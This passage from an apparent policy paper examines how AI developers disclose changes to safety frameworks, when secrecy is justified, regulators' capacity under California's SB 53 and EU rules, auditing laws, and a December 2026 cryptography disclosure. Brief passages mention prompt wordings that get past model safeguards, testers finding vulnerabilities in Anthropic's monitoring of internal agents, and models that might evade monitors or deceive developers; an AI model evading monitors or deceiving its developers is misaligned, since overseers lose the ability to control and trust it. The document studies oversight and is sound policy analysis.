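Separately from the twelve pairs, Zhu traced the revision of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Zhu found 61 commitments across the two versions, of which 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, making five material changes. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, so readers could find all five changes, and both the strict and lenient rates are zero. Without the redline, readers would have had two short written accounts, which announced three of the changes. The accounts partially announced a fourth,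 about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and omitted the fifth, about which internal models those reports must cover. The strict rate would then be 2/5 (40%) and the lenient rate 1/5 (20%).

Most revisions come without a redline. For the eight pairs of versions where the developer published some account, those accounts left out 64% of the 392 material changes on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account. Anthropic's account of its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, ran to more than 14,000 words but left out 58 of 86 material changes on the strict measure. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of progress, from one of its danger thresholds, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

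Zhu also found that 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't measure how much the frameworks shrank overall. If every addition counts as a strengthening, which is generous, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48%. Zhu also classed a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others.

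Developers' accounts were silent on 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones by the strict measure, and on 33% and 30% by the lenient one. Developers seem to mention the subject of a commitment about as often whether they weakened or strengthened it, but they seem less likely to say which way it changed if they weakened it. Zhu does not infer that they mean to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

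The coding is the study's main weakness. Anthropic's model Claude made the first pass under Zhu's written rules, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. No other person coded anything independently, and the models that checked the work were also versions of Claude, so they may make the same mistakes. When two of them recoded a sample of 50 items, they agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether the developer had announced a change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. That distinction affects only the strict rate of 64%, so the 30% rate is more reliable.

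SB 53 already gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either with a general statement that it has made some requirements more flexible. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet most of this duty, but it can also overload readers, on a smaller scale, by mixing important edits with trivial ones. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, and Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five material changes.

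Readers need the old text of a document to check a list of changes to it. Anthropic keeps an itemized list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which had gone through four versions by July 2026. It has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't use that site to check whether the list is complete.

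## Information unsafe to publish, and regulators' capacity to use it

Even a developer that wrote clearly and listed every change to its safety framework would have good reason to keep some facts private. Suppose it finds that its new model can explain how to make a virus more infectious, and that a certain wording of the request gets past the model's safeguards. An outsider checking the developer's safety claims would need to see the model's answers and the wording that produced them, but the same information would help someone who wanted to make the virus. Ananny and Crawford count harm among the limits of transparency, and here the harm could be very large.

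The model's answers are hazardous information, meaning true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. They remain dangerous however long the developer waits to publish them. The wording that defeats the safeguards is a security detail, which is dangerous to publish only until the developer fixes the weakness. The developer may also want to hide how much computing power it used to train the model. That figure is a trade secret, valuable because competitors don't know it, and keeping it secret mainly protects the developer.

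Cofone and Strandburg warn that trade secrecy can also be a pretext. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether competitors already know the information. If they do, publishing it does the company little harm.

### Whether secrecy makes systems safer

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report, and SB 53 drew on it. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security, but they think the AI industry is so secretive that it could disclose much more before the conflict became serious. A general description of a risk gives attackers little help, especially if researchers have already demonstrated the same risk in other models.

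Computer security experts distrust "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Attackers may find a flaw anyway, and secrecy keeps away the people who would have reported it. The alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before publishing the details.

Reporting flaws is harder to organise in AI because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. The finder may need to warn several developers, as well as businesses that have built products on their models. Bommasani and colleagues say the channels for doing so are badly lacking. Many developers' terms of service also forbid the research that would uncover such flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for people who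 test models in the public interest.

Coordinated disclosure works only if someone can fix the flaw. A developer can train its model to refuse questions about viruses, but it cannot change how viruses work, so advance notice does not make the model's answers safe to publish. The California report's reply is therefore strong for security details but weak for hazardous information. Its claim that obscurity will not work for AI also rests only on an analogy with computer security.

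### Publishing less and telling regulators more

The usual compromise is to give the public a general account and the regulator a fuller one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes elements of both. It lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

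The same clause covers trade secrets and threats to public safety. The developer is the first to judge whether either applies, and a reader who suspects a pretext has only the developer's description as evidence.

California has stricter protections for the reports it receives. Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must also restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. These rules should make developers more willing to write frankly, but they also prevent journalists and researchers from finding out whether the office acted on a report.

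Internal use is the area where outsiders can see least for themselves. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list 15 questions for developers whose staff use AI models for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. They would start with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond to them?
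- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the process for training its most advanced models does a human expert review?

For most of the sensitive answers, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. A developer can usually publish how it trains a model to behave well, since this reveals no particular weakness. The design of the system that monitors the model needs more protection, partly because the model might use the information to evade the monitor.

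Disclosing some trade secrets could also affect people outside the firm. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a less detailed figure, or giving the exact figure only to a regulator or to a third party under a confidentiality agreement.

The proposal lets developers decide what to publish and what to report privately until the risks are clearer. A developer could use that discretion to keep embarrassing information from the public. But a developer that had to publish every weakness it found might not look as hard for them, which is a reason to keep some reviews confidential.

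### One test result and three readers

Suppose a developer tests an internal model on 100 simulated computer networks. The model breaks into 40 of them without help, while the previous model managed 10.

The public might learn only that the new model is much better at hacking than anything the developer sells, and that staff need approval to use it. A journalist could ask why the developer is using it at all, a legislator could call a hearing, and a bank could hurry to update its software. But none of them could tell whether the simulated networks were as well defended as real ones.

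A regulator could learn the score. In California, the developer might include it in its regular summary of internal risks for Cal OES. Officials could compare it with the danger threshold in the developer's published safety framework. If the framework required a new safeguard at that threshold and the developer had not added one, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty. But the score would not show how hard the testers had tried, and the same model might have broken into 70 networks with better tools.

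An auditor with access to the model could find that out by repeating the test. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the independent evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found ways past safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, after the companies gave them access to unreleased versions. But an auditor usually cannot make the developer change anything, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from publishing what it found.

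The test result is most useful if these readers can share information. An auditor who found the higher figure could report it to the regulator, which could act on it and publish the conclusion without the attacks. If the auditor reports only to the developer, the regulator still has only the lower figure of 40.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

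The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them. Users have to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the move takes time. Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. Publishing the methods in the meantime would help attackers a great deal, and defenders do not need them to start moving.

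Anthropic had been more open when the risks were lower. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Withholding the methods gains an unknown amount of time. The joint statement notes that American companies are not the only ones doing AI research, and since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too. This supports the doubts about obscurity raised in the California report. The companies may still have been right to withhold the methods, because even a year of secrecy is useful if defenders spend it moving to the new standards.

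Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On December 2, three US agencies announced, without giving details, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against the post-quantum standards meant to replace that cryptography. A reader could reasonably have wondered whether the government was urging people to adopt a replacement that was also broken.

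On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion by saying that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

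The public had to take the finding on trust, but the US government could use what the companies told it because the National Security Agency has its own cryptographers. The agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration and remove several unapproved encryption methods. Agencies that regulate AI seldom have that much expertise in the subject of a report.

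### What regulators can do with the reports

When developers publish less and report more to a regulator, the regulator has to do more of the checking that the public would otherwise do. It needs staff who understand the reports and have time to read them. It also needs access to the models and records behind the reports, and the power to act on what it learns.

The European Union's AI Office can request documentation, test a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Enforcement began in August 2026, and the office sent its first requests for information on August 24. The EU unit responsible had 36 staff at the time, and an open letter called for 160 by 2030. Staffing matters because evaluating even one model can take specialists weeks, as Rein's work at Anthropic suggests. Officials also have to know what to ask for,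 which is difficult if a developer has told nobody outside the company that a model exists.

California has less power over developers and divides the work among several bodies. Stanford Law School criticizes SB 53 for creating no dedicated regulator. Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

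Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports and what they can send, but does not give the number of staff who will read the reports. A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to report a stolen model, but it is less obviously equipped to judge a report that a model deceived its developer, which can also be a critical safety incident under the law.

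The reports may contain little to analyse. SB 53 requires the reporting system to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The office must review developers' reports, but it could seldom tell from a short statement why a model misbehaved or whether the developer had fixed the problem.

The public will see only summaries of critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports. According to the security vendor ObjectSecurity, Cal OES and the attorney general must publish these annually from January 2027, with the details anonymized and combined. If developers report only one or two incidents, Cal OES may struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which company was involved.

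The state's first summary could also omit important incidents. California officials placed the Hugging Face break-in below the reporting threshold, but OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Readers using the summary to judge how well developers respond to incidents might miss this one.

### Pairing disclosure with verification

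Defenders of SB 53 can answer that it is too early to expect the law to close the gap. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which legislators who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. Scott Singer led the writing of the Carnegie report and was also a lead writer of the California report. Both reports recommend that governments pair disclosure with outside verification.

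This is a good defence of disclosure as a first step. It also holds the disclosed evidence to a demanding standard, because legislators could write worse rules if that evidence is false or incomplete. The Carnegie report itself says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders without access to internal models will find it hard to confirm what a developer reports about them, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a false written statement can be used against the developer that made it. That risk deters a developer only if it expects someone to discover the truth. They also cite a 2026 METR assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. The assessment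 shows that outsiders can check internal models, at least when developers agree to it.

California has begun to build a system for such checks. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise and is independent of the company it assesses. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

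The other law, AB 1405, requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that national and international standards for AI auditing are still developing and that separate Californian rules could add to the confusion.

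SB 813 makes audits voluntary for developers. They have some reason to hire an auditor, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm may take account of an audit that followed the recognized standards. But a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the audit, whereas Illinois requires large developers to undergo one.

The California law also leaves a gap in what outsiders will learn, because the annual report that recognized auditors must send to the agency and the legislature need not include what they found. The report must cover the auditors' methods, funding and independence, and auditors may redact information from it on much the same grounds as developers can under SB 53.
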